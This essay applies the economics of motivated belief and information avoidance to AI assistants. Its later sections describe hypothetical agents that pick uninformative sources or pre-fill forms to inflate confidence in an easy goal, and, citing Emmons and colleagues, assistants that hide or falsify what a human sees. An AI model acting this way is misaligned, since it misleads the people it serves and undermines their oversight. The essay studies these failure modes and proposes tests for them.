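In Deimen and Rivera Mora's example, a patient's health is equally likely to be decent or poor. Surgery is worth 2/3 in either case. A minor treatment is worth 1 if her health is decent and 0 if it is poor. She also receives √p − √0.5 from believing with probability p that her health is decent. The table gives her expected payoff, calculated from these numbers, with no test, with a test that is right 95% of the time, and with a conclusive test.

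| Reasoning constraint | No test | 95% test | Conclusive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Deductive | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The unconstrained patient welcomes both tests. If the result is bad, she has the surgery while believing that her chance of decent health is 2/3, the most hopeful belief under which she would still agree to it. The deductive patient does the same after a bad result from the 95% test, because that result isn't conclusive. A conclusive bad result would rule out her hopeful belief, so she would give up as much as 0.17 to avoid the conclusive test. The Bayesian patient also prefers no test to a conclusive one, but by a smaller margin, because she has no comforting illusion to lose.

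Deimen and Rivera Mora prove that a more informative signal is at least as good for the agent in every decision problem, including those with belief-dependent payoffs, if and only if

B(μ) ⊆ B(μ′) whenever μ′ leaves open no state that μ rules out.

The set of beliefs the agent can choose from must never shrink as the evidence rules out more states. If two beliefs rule out the same states, the agent must therefore have the same options under both. A Bayesian agent fails this condition, because evidence that moves it from 30% to 60% takes away the option of believing 30%.

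To see why the condition is sufficient, consider a belief that is an average of two others. The average leaves open every state that either of them leaves open, so the agent could believe at each of the others anything it could believe at the average. After hearing the news, the agent can keep the belief and act it would have chosen without the news, or switch to something better. The value of its position is therefore convex in μ, and the rest follows as in Good's proof.

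Conversely, suppose some news would make the agent give up a belief. If the agent has only one possible act, and its payoff is 1 when it holds that belief and 0 otherwise, it does better without the news. This half of the proof needs a payoff that depends on belief, so the theorem does not contradict Good's.

Deimen and Rivera Mora also identify weaker conditions under which an agent always gains from better information. This holds for a deductive agent if no signal can rule anything out, and for an agent that can revise its beliefs only upwards if it never wants to revise them downwards. An examiner should therefore ask whether the limits on an agent's beliefs exclude any belief it would want to hold.

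### Avoidance and distortion as substitutes

The theorem implies that an agent that avoids information must face some limit on what it can believe. An agent that could believe anything would have no reason to avoid evidence, because it could look and then disregard the result. In the table, the unconstrained patient would give up 0.24 for the conclusive test, although the test improves the choice of treatment by only 0.17 for someone with no feelings about her health. An examiner who tested her only for avoidance would conclude that she was unusually keen to learn.

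The impatient person shows the same substitution. She was willing to give up 0.25 to avoid learning her return. Once she can forget bad news for free, looking costs her nothing. In the earlier case with three possible returns, she would even give up something to look. By forgetting only a return of 1.5, she could get 1.625 without an adviser's help, compared with 1.5 if she stays ignorant. (These calculations are inferences from Bénabou and Tirole's model.)

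People at risk of Huntington's disease may have explained away symptoms because symptoms are ambiguous, and refused the genetic test because it is conclusive and refusing it was the only way to keep hoping. If this explanation is right, an agent that distorts ambiguous evidence will start to avoid evidence when it becomes conclusive.

The substitution is incomplete if distortion is costly, because Deimen and Rivera Mora assume that every belief in the permitted set is free. Caplin and Leahy suggest that wishful thinkers may also show willful ignorance, and their formula indicates why. For a fixed act, the best a wishful thinker can achieve is

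(1/θ) × ln(Σ γ̄(ω) exp(θu(ω))),

which is concave in γ̄, so she dislikes information that she cannot use. Suppose the person with the chore has already put it off. Her position is worth −0.99 to her, after subtracting the cost of the distortion. If someone tells her whether she will be free, she can no longer pretend, and she can expect −1.25 at the true odds. She would give up as much as 0.26 not to be told.

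Experiments have found distortion and avoidance together. Bénabou describes two studies, by Möbius and colleagues and by Eil and Rao, in which participants received feedback on how they ranked in intelligence. Eil and Rao's study also covered attractiveness. Participants responded too little to bad news and more accurately to good news. At the end, those with favourable beliefs about their rank were willing to pay to learn it, while those with unfavourable beliefs were willing to pay not to. A test for only one of these behaviours could therefore miss the other.

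### Learners that ignore their own selection

A learning agent can distort evidence without deleting anything if it chooses whom to ask and then updates as though it had chosen at random. The awareness parameter measures the resulting error. (Applying it to learning agents is an inference.)

Suppose the booking agent now thinks the traveller is equally likely to care about speed or cost, and it consults her colleagues. If she cares about cost, half of them know and will say so, and the rest will say nothing. If she cares about speed, none of them will mention cost. The agent can recognise a group of colleagues who hardly know her, only 10% of whom would know if she cared about cost. It asks people from this group, but its update rule still assumes that each person had a 50% chance of knowing.

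In the memory formula, m is the chance that bad news gets through. The true value here is 0.1, but the agent assumes 0.5. If m̂ is the assumed value, the agent's belief after one silent reply is the same as that of a forgetful person with awareness

x = (1 − m̂)/(1 − m) = 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

The error grows with each additional colleague, if they learn about the traveller independently.

| Colleagues asked, all silent about cost | Agent's belief in speed | Belief the evidence supports | Equivalent awareness |
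|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

Asking more people has made the agent more confident without giving it any more information. After five silent replies, it values the flight at 9.7 and books it. On the evidence, the flight is worth only 6.3, less than the 7 the agent could have had from the train.

An agent scored by its final belief may seek out this error. Suppose the coach is sold out, so the best booking for a traveller who wants to save money is the train, worth 7. If the agent questions five colleagues picked at random, it can expect a score of 8.4. If it questions five who hardly know the traveller, its expected score rises to 9.1, because it will probably hear no objection to the flight. The traveller can then expect only 6.4, less than if the agent had booked the train without asking anyone.

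An agent can choose its respondents and stay calibrated if its update rule takes the choice into account. If it used the correct figure of 10%, its average belief would stay at 0.5, and it would recognize that these colleagues were poor sources. An examiner can therefore hold the facts fixed, vary how the agent selects respondents, and check whether its average belief changes. In this example, the average stays at 0.5 when the agent questions five colleagues at random, but rises to 0.77 when it questions the five poorly informed ones.

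The same reasoning applies to an agent that can delete records, with m as the chance that an unwelcome record survives. Bénabou and Tirole note that a person who forgets bad news must also forget her effort to forget it, or she could work out what happened. A deletion log would help a machine correct itself in the same way, but only if its update rule uses the log.

### Evidence from people

Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tested how the effect of bad news on beliefs changes over time. Participants solved ten standard intelligence-test puzzles, and Zimmermann ranked each participant in a group of ten. Participants then learned whether they ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen group members, so people of equal ability could receive different news. Some reported their beliefs about their rank the same day and others a month later.

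On the day of the feedback, beliefs moved in the right direction after both good and bad news, with little sign of asymmetry. A month later, good news still affected beliefs, but the effect of bad news had largely faded. Participants also recalled bad feedback less accurately. Larger payments for accurate recall improved it, which suggests that people had suppressed the memory without erasing it. The effect of bad news also faded less if Zimmermann announced in advance that participants would later be paid for judging their rank accurately. An examiner who questioned an agent only right after showing it the evidence could miss this kind of distortion.

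People can also acquire false memories, contrary to the assumption in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Bénabou reports an experiment by Chew and colleagues, who asked people two months after an intelligence test whether they had answered certain questions correctly. Participants were six times as likely to mistake a wrong answer for a right one as to make the opposite mistake. When shown questions that had not been on the test, 56% remembered answering them correctly and 9% incorrectly.

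These results concern memory. The evidence on how people weigh new information is mixed. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) lists three studies that found people gave more weight to good news than to bad, and five that did not. Thaler therefore designed a test in which a message would tell a Bayesian nothing about its source. About 1,000 Americans estimated quantities such as crime rates, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and judged which source had sent it.

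Since a participant had just said both directions were equally likely, neither message should have affected her trust in the source. But participants thought messages that favoured their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that corrected them. An examiner could give a learning agent a similar task, using quantities that affect how easily it can satisfy its goal.

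How a person handles competing explanations may also affect how much incentives bias their beliefs. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, had participants infer which of two urns a ball came from when two different models could explain its colour. Paying them more if the ball came from a particular urn raised their belief in that urn by 1.7 percentage points overall. The rise was 0.5 points among those who averaged over the two models, and 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who relied on whichever model fitted best. A learner that keeps only its most likely account of what people want might be easier to bias than one that averages over several, though the experiment did not test goal learning.

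### When apparent bias is Bayesian

Some apparent overconfidence can arise without any distortion of evidence. Bénabou acknowledges an argument by Benoît and Dubra that people who rate themselves highly may be drawing reasonable conclusions from private experience. Suppose half of all drivers are skilled and never have accidents, while unskilled drivers have a 40% chance of an accident each year. After a year, 80% of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should be 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% confident of being skilled. So 80% of drivers can conclude, without making a mistake, that they are probably in the better half.

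Bayes' rule restricts the average belief, but not how many people are optimistic. The 20% of drivers who have had accidents know that they are unskilled, and the average belief across all drivers is still 50%. An examiner should therefore not accuse an agent of bias just because it usually favours the easier goal. The examiner needs many cases with a known right goal to check whether the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Bénabou replies that later experiments designed to exclude Benoît and Dubra's explanation still found overconfidence, and Thaler's design excludes it as well.

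Thaler cites researchers who attribute most of people's errors to unmotivated causes, such as lazy thinking or a general reluctance to update. That would describe a learner that responds too little to all evidence, but not one that does so only when the evidence favours a harder goal.

A persistent bias towards good news can have more than one source. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, show that a tendency to remember positive experiences can lead to the same long-run behaviour as fixed overconfidence that no evidence can change. They argue that if a person with selective memory receives criticism together with praise on another matter, she will recall the criticism more often, and her long-run bias will shrink. The same change in feedback would not reduce fixed overconfidence.

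## Does the agent treat its own choices as evidence?

An agent that cannot avoid or distort evidence may still be able to produce it. People do this when they self-signal, which means choosing an act partly for what they will later infer from it about their own character or values. For example, someone might give to charity partly to feel generous. A learning agent can make a related mistake if it infers people's values from data that include traces of its own actions.

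### Acting to impress oneself

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, credit Bodner and Prelec with the first signalling model in which the sender and the receiver are the same person. One part of the self feels what it wants and chooses. The other part cannot observe those feelings and has to infer them from the choice. In Bodner and Prelec's model, the total utility of an act x to a person of type θ is

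u(x, θ) + λ × Σ over θ′ of P(θ′ | x) v(θ′).

The first term is the utility of the outcome. The second is diagnostic utility, the utility of what the act reveals about her. v(θ′) is how much she would like to be type θ′, P(θ′ | x) is the probability she will assign to being that type after seeing herself do x, and λ is how much diagnostic utility matters to her.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to be disciplined or undisciplined. A run in the rain is worth 1 to her if she is disciplined and −1 if she is not, and believing with probability p that she is disciplined is worth 3p. When the alarm rings, she can feel whether she wants to go, but later she will remember only whether she went. The result depends on how she interprets her own acts.

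If she takes her acts at face value, she assumes that she ran because she wanted to, so she treats a run as proof that she is disciplined. Even an undisciplined person then runs, because −1 + 3 = 2 is more than the 0 she gets by staying in bed. Both types run and conclude that they are disciplined, so the average belief rises from 0.5 to 1.

Now suppose she discounts for the motive. She knows she would have run whether or not she was disciplined, so she learns nothing from the run and her belief stays at 0.5, which is worth 1.5. But staying in bed would prove that she is undisciplined, so the undisciplined type still runs, for a total of 0.5 instead of 0. Her average belief is now correct, but on average she is 0.5 worse off than if she had done what she wanted, because the undisciplined type makes herself run in the rain.

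### Forgotten motives

In a 2011 article on identity and morals, Bénabou and Tirole attribute the division within the self to forgetting. People know their motives when they act, but later they remember the act better than the motive, so they infer their values from what they did. Bénabou and Tirole point out that acts are easier to recall and document than the mixture of urges, guilt and pride behind them.

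Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe how this can escalate. A person can invest in things, such as professional skills or ties to a religious group, that are worth more to her if she has a particular identity. The more of these she has, the more she wants to believe she has that identity, and the more strongly she believes it, the more she invests. A workaholic can end up worse off through this cycle.

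Self-signalling of this kind requires that a person is unsure of her type, that her actions depend on it, that she will have limited access to her motives later, and that she cares which type she is. If the runner already knew how disciplined she was, or if both types liked running equally, a run would reveal nothing. If she didn't care how disciplined she was, she would have no reason to influence her belief about it. The degree of access to her motives also matters. If the chance that she will remember wanting to stay in bed is above two in three, a run can add less than 1 to the value of her belief even when she takes it at face value, so an undisciplined person would not run.

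### The hidden-information game

The best-known evidence that people manage their self-image comes from an experiment in which they could avoid a revealing choice. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a version of the dictator game, in which a dictator divides money between herself and a passive receiver. The dictator chose between two options, and the receiver's payoff also depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing.

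| Option | Dictator receives | Receiver gets if interests conflict | Receiver gets if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline treatment, 19 dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, and 74% of them chose B, giving up $1 so that the receiver would gain $4. In the hidden-information treatment, 32 dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button for free to find out which one they were playing, but 44% chose without doing so.

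When interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators in the hidden-information treatment chose B, half the baseline share. Of those who looked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, about the same as in the baseline. Everyone who faced a conflict without looking chose A.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple concern for the receiver. A dictator who would give up $1 to add $4 to someone else's payoff should want to know whether she can. Only a dictator who would choose A regardless has no use for the information, and the baseline suggests that about 26% of people are like that. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. People were also less generous in two other treatments that blurred responsibility. In one, either of two dictators could secure a fair outcome, and in the other, a computer might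 choose at random before the dictator did.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies with a total of 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others, and having the option to avoid it reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covered 14 studies that used Dana, Weber and Kuang's game. In these, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, though the share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. In an experiment by Lind and colleagues, which an AEA RCT Registry entry describes as close to the original design, 78% of dictators looked at the information.

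People also avoid the choice itself. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Lazear and colleagues in which participants could either divide a sum with someone else or leave with a smaller sum, in which case the other person got nothing. Both selfish and generous people should stay, either to keep the larger sum or to share it. Yet a significant fraction left, even though the overwhelming majority shared something when they had to play.

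### Why ignorance can protect a self-image

A dictator who doesn't look knows that she chose not to look, so she might be expected to conclude that she is selfish. Grossman and van der Weele show why even a Bayesian need not draw that conclusion. In their model, a person decides whether to look at the effect of helping, and then whether to help. Her utility is

a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | what she knew and did].

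Here a is 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, c is what helping costs her, W is the benefit to others, and θ is how much she cares about that benefit. I is 1 if she looks and 0 if she doesn't, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is her self-image, the generosity she would infer from her own conduct, multiplied by its importance μ.

Suppose helping costs 6 and has an 80% chance of bringing someone else a benefit of 10. Otherwise it does nothing. Looking is free. Selfish people make up 20% of the population and care about neither others nor their self-image. Another 40% are moderates, who count another person's gain at half its value, and the remaining 40% are generous and count it in full. Moderates and generous people give their self-image a weight of 1.5. Selfish people look because they are curious. The table shows an equilibrium of the model with these numbers.

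| Conduct | Who behaves this way | Inferred generosity | Worth to a moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look or help | Moderates | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Looks, finds that help is useful, helps | Generous people | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Looks, finds that help is useful, refuses | Selfish people | 0 | 0 |
| Looks, finds that help is useless, doesn't help | Generous and selfish people | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A moderate who finds out whether her help is useful can expect a payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Staying ignorant is worth 0.75, so she would give up as much as 0.15 to avoid finding out. If she knew her help was useful, she would give it, because refusing would put her in the same group as the selfish. But apart from its effect on her self-image, helping is worth −1 to her. She stays ignorant to avoid choosing between helping against her own interest and feeling ashamed of refusing.

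Not looking lowers her self-image from the population average of 0.6 to 0.5, rather than to 0, because the people who don't look are moderates. She can also truthfully tell herself that she would have helped if she had known. Nobody in this example is deceived, since inferred generosity averages 0.6 across the population, the same as actual generosity.

The excuse works only when help is likely to be useful. If the chance were below 50%, a moderate would do better to look, because she would probably learn that she had no obligation to help. The excuse also depends on how people interpret ignorance. Grossman and van der Weele find a second equilibrium in which ignorance damages self-image more than knowingly refusing to help. If not looking counted as proof of selfishness in the example, a moderate would get 0 from it. She would instead look, help if help was useful, and expect to get 0.28.

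Simply considering a question can damage a person's self-image. Bénabou and Henkel give the example of someone who refuses to consider what she would gain by betraying her group, because considering it would suggest that her loyalty is weak. To predict whether an agent will ask a question, an examiner therefore needs to know what the agent would infer from asking it.

Grossman and van der Weele tested their model in two experiments. In the first, some dictators could find out which version of the game they were in before they chose an option, as in the original game. Others had to state what they would do in each version before they could look. When dictators could look before choosing, 54% stayed ignorant, compared with 26% when they could look only afterwards. If people looked in order to choose better, more of them would have looked beforehand. Dictators who had already committed to a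 choice for each version had less to gain from ignorance.

In the second experiment, the share of dictators who stayed ignorant more than doubled when looking cost 0.50 euros and fell by more than half when not looking cost 0.50 euros. But 12% of dictators paid to stay ignorant, which nobody who cared only about the payoffs would do. The groups were small, and in one of the two tests, the difference between 12% and zero was significant only at the 10% level. Grossman and van der Weele also asked receivers to rate dictators' conduct on a five-point scale. Among dictators who took the larger payoff, receivers rated those who had not looked more favourably.

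### Other reasons for not looking

Clicking a button takes a little effort and delays payment, and people may judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these reasons not to click by having dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the receiver's payoffs. Of the dictators, 53% chose the other folder. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen which folder, so a wish to impress them is unlikely to explain the result. However, the study had only 54 participants, 27 of them dictators.

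The default still matters a great deal. Grossman and Hua describe a 2014 experiment in which far fewer dictators stayed ignorant of the payoffs when they had to choose actively whether to look, and almost none did when they saw the payoffs unless they opted out. One explanation is that ignorance is a weaker excuse when people actively choose it, but many people may also accept whatever the default is.

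Inattention probably explains more of the behaviour than early studies assumed. Bénabou and Henkel report a test by Exley and Kessler, who changed the game so that the dictator's share went to a third person. The dictator then had nothing to gain from being selfish and so needed no excuse, but the game was just as confusing. Fewer people avoided the information, but many still did. Exley and Kessler estimated that self-image accounts for 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game.

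People who stay ignorant are sometimes less generous to begin with, and Grossman and van der Weele's model predicts this sorting when looking is costly. They cite a study in which people who paid to learn whether a recipient was deserving gave more to deserving recipients than people who received the information without asking. But sorting alone cannot explain why ignorance is more common than selfishness in the baseline. Bénabou and Henkel also describe an experiment by Feiler in which some of the people who chose fairly when they had to know the payoffs avoided knowing them when they could.

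Two further explanations correspond to earlier checks. A dictator who would rather not give may avoid learning the receiver's situation to guard against her own later choice, fearing that the knowledge would tempt her to give. Bénabou and Henkel reply that this temptation probably comes from the shame of refusing, which is itself a matter of self-image. Grossman and van der Weele note that guilt could also make people avoid information, if guilt rises more and more steeply with the perceived probability of harm. Guilt would then be a belief-dependent payoff of the kind that makes people dislike information for its own sake. The timing experiment does not cleanly separate either explanation from self-signalling, because a dictator who has already committed herself can no longer be tempted and may already have faced her guilt.

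Whatever its cause, the preference for ignorance is often weak. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech (also described by Bénabou and Henkel), participants chose between taking money for themselves and donating the contents of an envelope, which might contain a $10 donation to charity. They could open the envelope before choosing. Slightly less than half left it closed when opening it was free. The share fell to about 30% when leaving it closed cost 10 cents, and rose to about 70% when opening it cost 10 cents. An examiner who tested an agent at only one price could therefore get a misleading result.

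### When a learner meets the requirements

Applying self-signalling to preference-learning agents is an inference. For these agents, the uncertain "type" is what people value. Any useful preference learner meets the first two requirements, since it is uncertain about people's values and its data depend on those values. The examiner therefore needs to check the other two, which are that the agent's records omit its own part in producing the data and that its score depends on the belief it ends up with.

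An agent can treat the results of its own influence as evidence of what a person wants in several ways. It may recommend a flight and then record that the traveller chose to fly. It may fill in a form in advance and treat whatever she leaves unchanged as her answer. Or it may read something it wrote as if she had written it.

In the last case, the agent learns nothing. Suppose the booking agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller cares about speed, so it writes "prefers speed" in her profile. Later it reads the note as a statement from her that is right 80% of the time, and its belief rises to 86%. If it treats each rereading as a new statement, its belief reaches 96% after the second reading and 99% after the third. But the agent would have written the same note whatever the traveller wanted, so its belief should have stayed at 60%.

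Even an agent with no self-image can have a reason to avoid looking. The receivers in Grossman and van der Weele's experiment were more lenient towards dictators who had not looked. If people who rate an assistant's work judge it the same way, training on their ratings could reward the assistant for not finding out whom its actions would harm. Language models' own explanations show little sign of this so far. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let four models skip a safety check, and a classifier labelled none of their stated reasons as strategic ignorance.

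### Mistaking influence for preference

Suppose the booking agent sends the traveller a form that asks whether she cares more about speed or cost. It can leave the form blank or tick one of the answers in advance. If it ticks an answer, there is a 70% chance she will keep it without thinking and a 30% chance she will give her true preference. She always answers a blank form truthfully. As in the example with her colleagues, the coach is sold out, which leaves the flight (worth 10 if she wants speed and 0 if not) and the train (worth 7 either way).

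If the agent ticks "speed", the form will come back with that answer whenever the traveller wants speed and 70% of the time when she doesn't. The probability of a "speed" answer is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. An agent that models its own influence accounts for this, so its belief that she wants speed rises only from 0.6 to 0.6/0.88 ≈ 0.68 if the answer is "speed", and falls to 0 if the answer is "cost". Its average belief is still 0.88 × (0.6/0.88) + 0.12 × 0 = 0.6. The agent therefore satisfies conservation of expected ethics however it prepares the form, as long as the form doesn't change what the traveller wants.

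An agent that takes the answers at face value ignores its own action when it updates its belief, and treats a ticked box as though the traveller had ticked it. Its belief becomes 1 after "speed" and 0 after "cost", no matter how it prepared the form. The table compares the two learners, and its last two columns apply only to the face-value learner.

| Form | Average belief in speed, influence modelled | Average belief in speed, face value | Score the face-value learner expects | Value of its booking to the traveller |
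|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| "Speed" ticked | 0.60 | 0.88 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| "Cost" ticked | 0.60 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the face-value learner can predict how people respond to ticked boxes, and scores itself by the belief it ends up with, it will tick "speed". The traveller can then expect 6.8, less than the 7 she would have got if the agent had booked the train without asking. The learner that models its influence leaves the form blank, because an answer to a blank form is more informative and leads to better bookings. Its expected score is 8.8, compared with 7 if it ticks "speed".

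A partly correct model of influence gives partial protection. If the agent thinks only 50% of people leave a ticked box unchanged, ticking "speed" raises its average belief to 0.66. If it thinks 90% do, ticking "speed" lowers its average belief to 0.55. The agent can measure its influence by randomly ticking "speed" for some travellers and "cost" for others. Among travellers like this one, 88% of the first group and 18% of the second would answer "speed". The difference of 70 percentage points is the share who leave the box as it is.

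People seem to fall somewhere between the two learners. Bénabou and Henkel cite evidence that people who hide behind fairly transparent excuses feel less responsible for the selfish outcomes they cause. If people fully accounted for their own motives, such excuses could not make them feel less responsible on average.

### Records that confirm themselves

A face-value learner can go wrong even if it has no stake in the answer. Suppose the agent serves many travellers, 60% of whom want speed, and tries to save them time by ticking whichever answer is more common in its records. If "speed" is more common in its early records, it ticks "speed", and 88% of the forms come back with that answer. If "cost" happens to be more common, it ticks "cost", and only 18% come back with "speed". In both cases the new records support the agent's choice, so it has no reason to reconsider. Two copies of the same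 agent could end up with opposite views of the same population.

The pattern resembles Bénabou and Henkel's escalating commitments, in which acts strengthen the belief that motivated them. Here, though, the cause is a statistical error, not an attempt to hold a particular belief. A designer could correct the error by recording how the agent prepared each form and using that record in the update.

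An examiner can distinguish this error from deliberate steering by changing which goal is easier to satisfy. Suppose the flight is sold out and the coach is available again, so "cost" is now easier to satisfy than "speed". The travellers' preferences haven't changed, so an agent that only follows its records will keep ticking "speed", while an agent that is steering its own beliefs will switch to "cost".

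## Does the agent control what people see and want?

Ticking a box in advance changed the traveller's answer but not her preference. An assistant can also decide what she sees before she answers, and over time it can change what she wants. Good's theorem covers neither case, because it describes one person deciding alone.

### When other people react

Hirshleifer pointed out that free information can hurt people when others react to it. Suppose two farmers know that a storm will destroy one of their harvests, and each is equally likely to lose. The surviving harvest will be worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the money received. If they agree to share, each gets 50 for certain, which gives a utility of 7.07. But if a free public forecast identifies the unlucky farm before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast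 is then only 0.5 × 10 = 5.

If one farmer saw the forecast in secret, she would gain from it, because she would sign only if her own harvest was going to fail. She could expect 8.54. The public forecast does harm because the other farmer can act on it too.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals sometimes has to hide things from her if its actions affect what she observes. The paper cites a result by Bassan and colleagues about games in which extra information improves every equilibrium for all players, including games in which the players share a single payoff. But that result is for games in which each player moves once, at the same time.

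### Observation interference

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. Emmons and colleagues study a version in which each player sees only part of the world. They define observation interference as taking an action that gives the human a less informative signal than an otherwise equivalent action would.

Two actions are equivalent if they have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward. One of them interferes if, whatever the human does at the same time, its signal is a garbling of the other's but not the reverse.

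An assistant can interfere with what a human sees without deceiving her. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, although she will be less certain than she could have been.

An aligned assistant often has good reason to be open. In one example, it installs software on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human sees everything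 the assistant sees, there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for each of them, in which the assistant never takes an interfering action.

### Hiding things to pass on information

An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have no way to tell her except by changing what she sees. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. She gets a payoff of 1 if she installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise. If the list shows four versions and only one is compatible, she has a one-in-four chance of choosing it. If the assistant hides the other three, she always installs the compatible one.

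In Emmons and colleagues' example, the list contains ten versions, so the assistant can filter it in 1,024 ways. The assistant interferes unless it hides nothing, yet every optimal pair of policies requires it to interfere. The human can take the list at face value, without any special agreement with the assistant.

The incentive disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions are compatible. If the assistant can communicate with the human without limit or penalty, there is at least one optimal pair of policies in which it takes no interfering actions. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

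Hiding also destroys information. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for each product. The assistant sees the second number for some of them, and can only hide products from her. Suppose the human always picks the visible product with the highest first number, and the assistant sees all five second numbers. The average value of her choice can then be calculated. It is 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing and 1.42 if it hides the two or three products with the lowest second numbers. It falls back to 1.33 if the assistant hides four, because the human has only one product left and can't use her own information. If the assistant sees none of the second numbers, each product it hides lowers the average.

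### Judging the whole policy

If the human knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies. A policy interferes at this level if another policy would have the same effects on the world and on immediate rewards but would give the human more information, assuming she knows which policy the assistant follows.

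An example with a thermometer shows how far the two definitions can diverge. Suppose the thermometer by default displays a random number below zero when it is cold and above zero when it is warm. An assistant with a better idea of the temperature overwrites the display with its own estimate. Each overwrite, taken alone, replaces a real signal with a fixed number. But a human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the new display than from the old one.

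Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. The proof resembles the argument for garblings. If the assistant interferes in an optimal pair, its policy can be replaced with the more informative one. The human can blur the extra information and act as before, so the new pair does no worse. To avoid an endless series of ever more informative policies, Emmons and colleagues choose the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the world.

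This extends Good's theorem to two decision-makers with a common goal, but only if the human adapts her policy to the assistant's. Real people may not, which gives the assistant two more reasons to interfere.

### Hiding things to learn what someone wants

Suppose a woman is choosing between two computers for a job, one with an ordinary Intel processor and the other with an ordinary AMD processor. Getting the brand she prefers is worth 1 to her. She cares much more about whether her jobs run on ordinary or graphics processors. The assistant will later have to make that choice for her, and getting it right will be worth 10. For each preference, the assistant considers both options equally likely.

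If it shows her the truth, she picks her favourite brand, which says nothing about graphics processors. She gets 1 now and an average of 5 later. If the assistant makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, for a total of 10.5 instead of 6. (The set-up and payoffs come from Emmons and colleagues, and the totals follow from them.)

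An assistant that does this falsifies what the human sees to learn more about its own goal, so an examiner who checked only whether the assistant avoids evidence would not detect this.

Emmons and colleagues show two ways to remove the incentive. The human could use her choice as a code, taking the first computer if she likes graphics processors and the second if she doesn't. They consider this implausible because she would have to ignore which computer she actually prefers. The other way is to let her state her preference through a two-way channel, since a channel that only carries messages from the assistant to her is not enough. Asking her is the obvious remedy for one decision, but it becomes a burden when there are many.

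### Hiding things to make a choice easier

People also make mistakes, and extra information can make mistakes more likely. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of noisy choice, in which a person picks option a with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected value of a).

A woman has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a garbling of it, a summary that says only which setting is better. The table shows her expected payoff at different levels of β, where a higher β means she chooses more reliably. Emmons and colleagues report the payoffs for β = 1, and the others follow from the same formula.

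| β | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

When β is 1, she almost never errs if the manual shows that the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27% of the time if it shows 1. With the summary, the better setting always appears to be worth 4, and she errs less than 2% of the time. The assistant therefore does better to show her the summary when β is above about 0.77. Below that, her choices are noisier and the manual is better, because she errs less when she knows that the better setting is worth 7, which is when an error would lose the most.

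The incentive disappears if she always chooses the better setting. It also depends heavily on the model of error. The result requires only that people err more often when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but its length does not enter the calculation.

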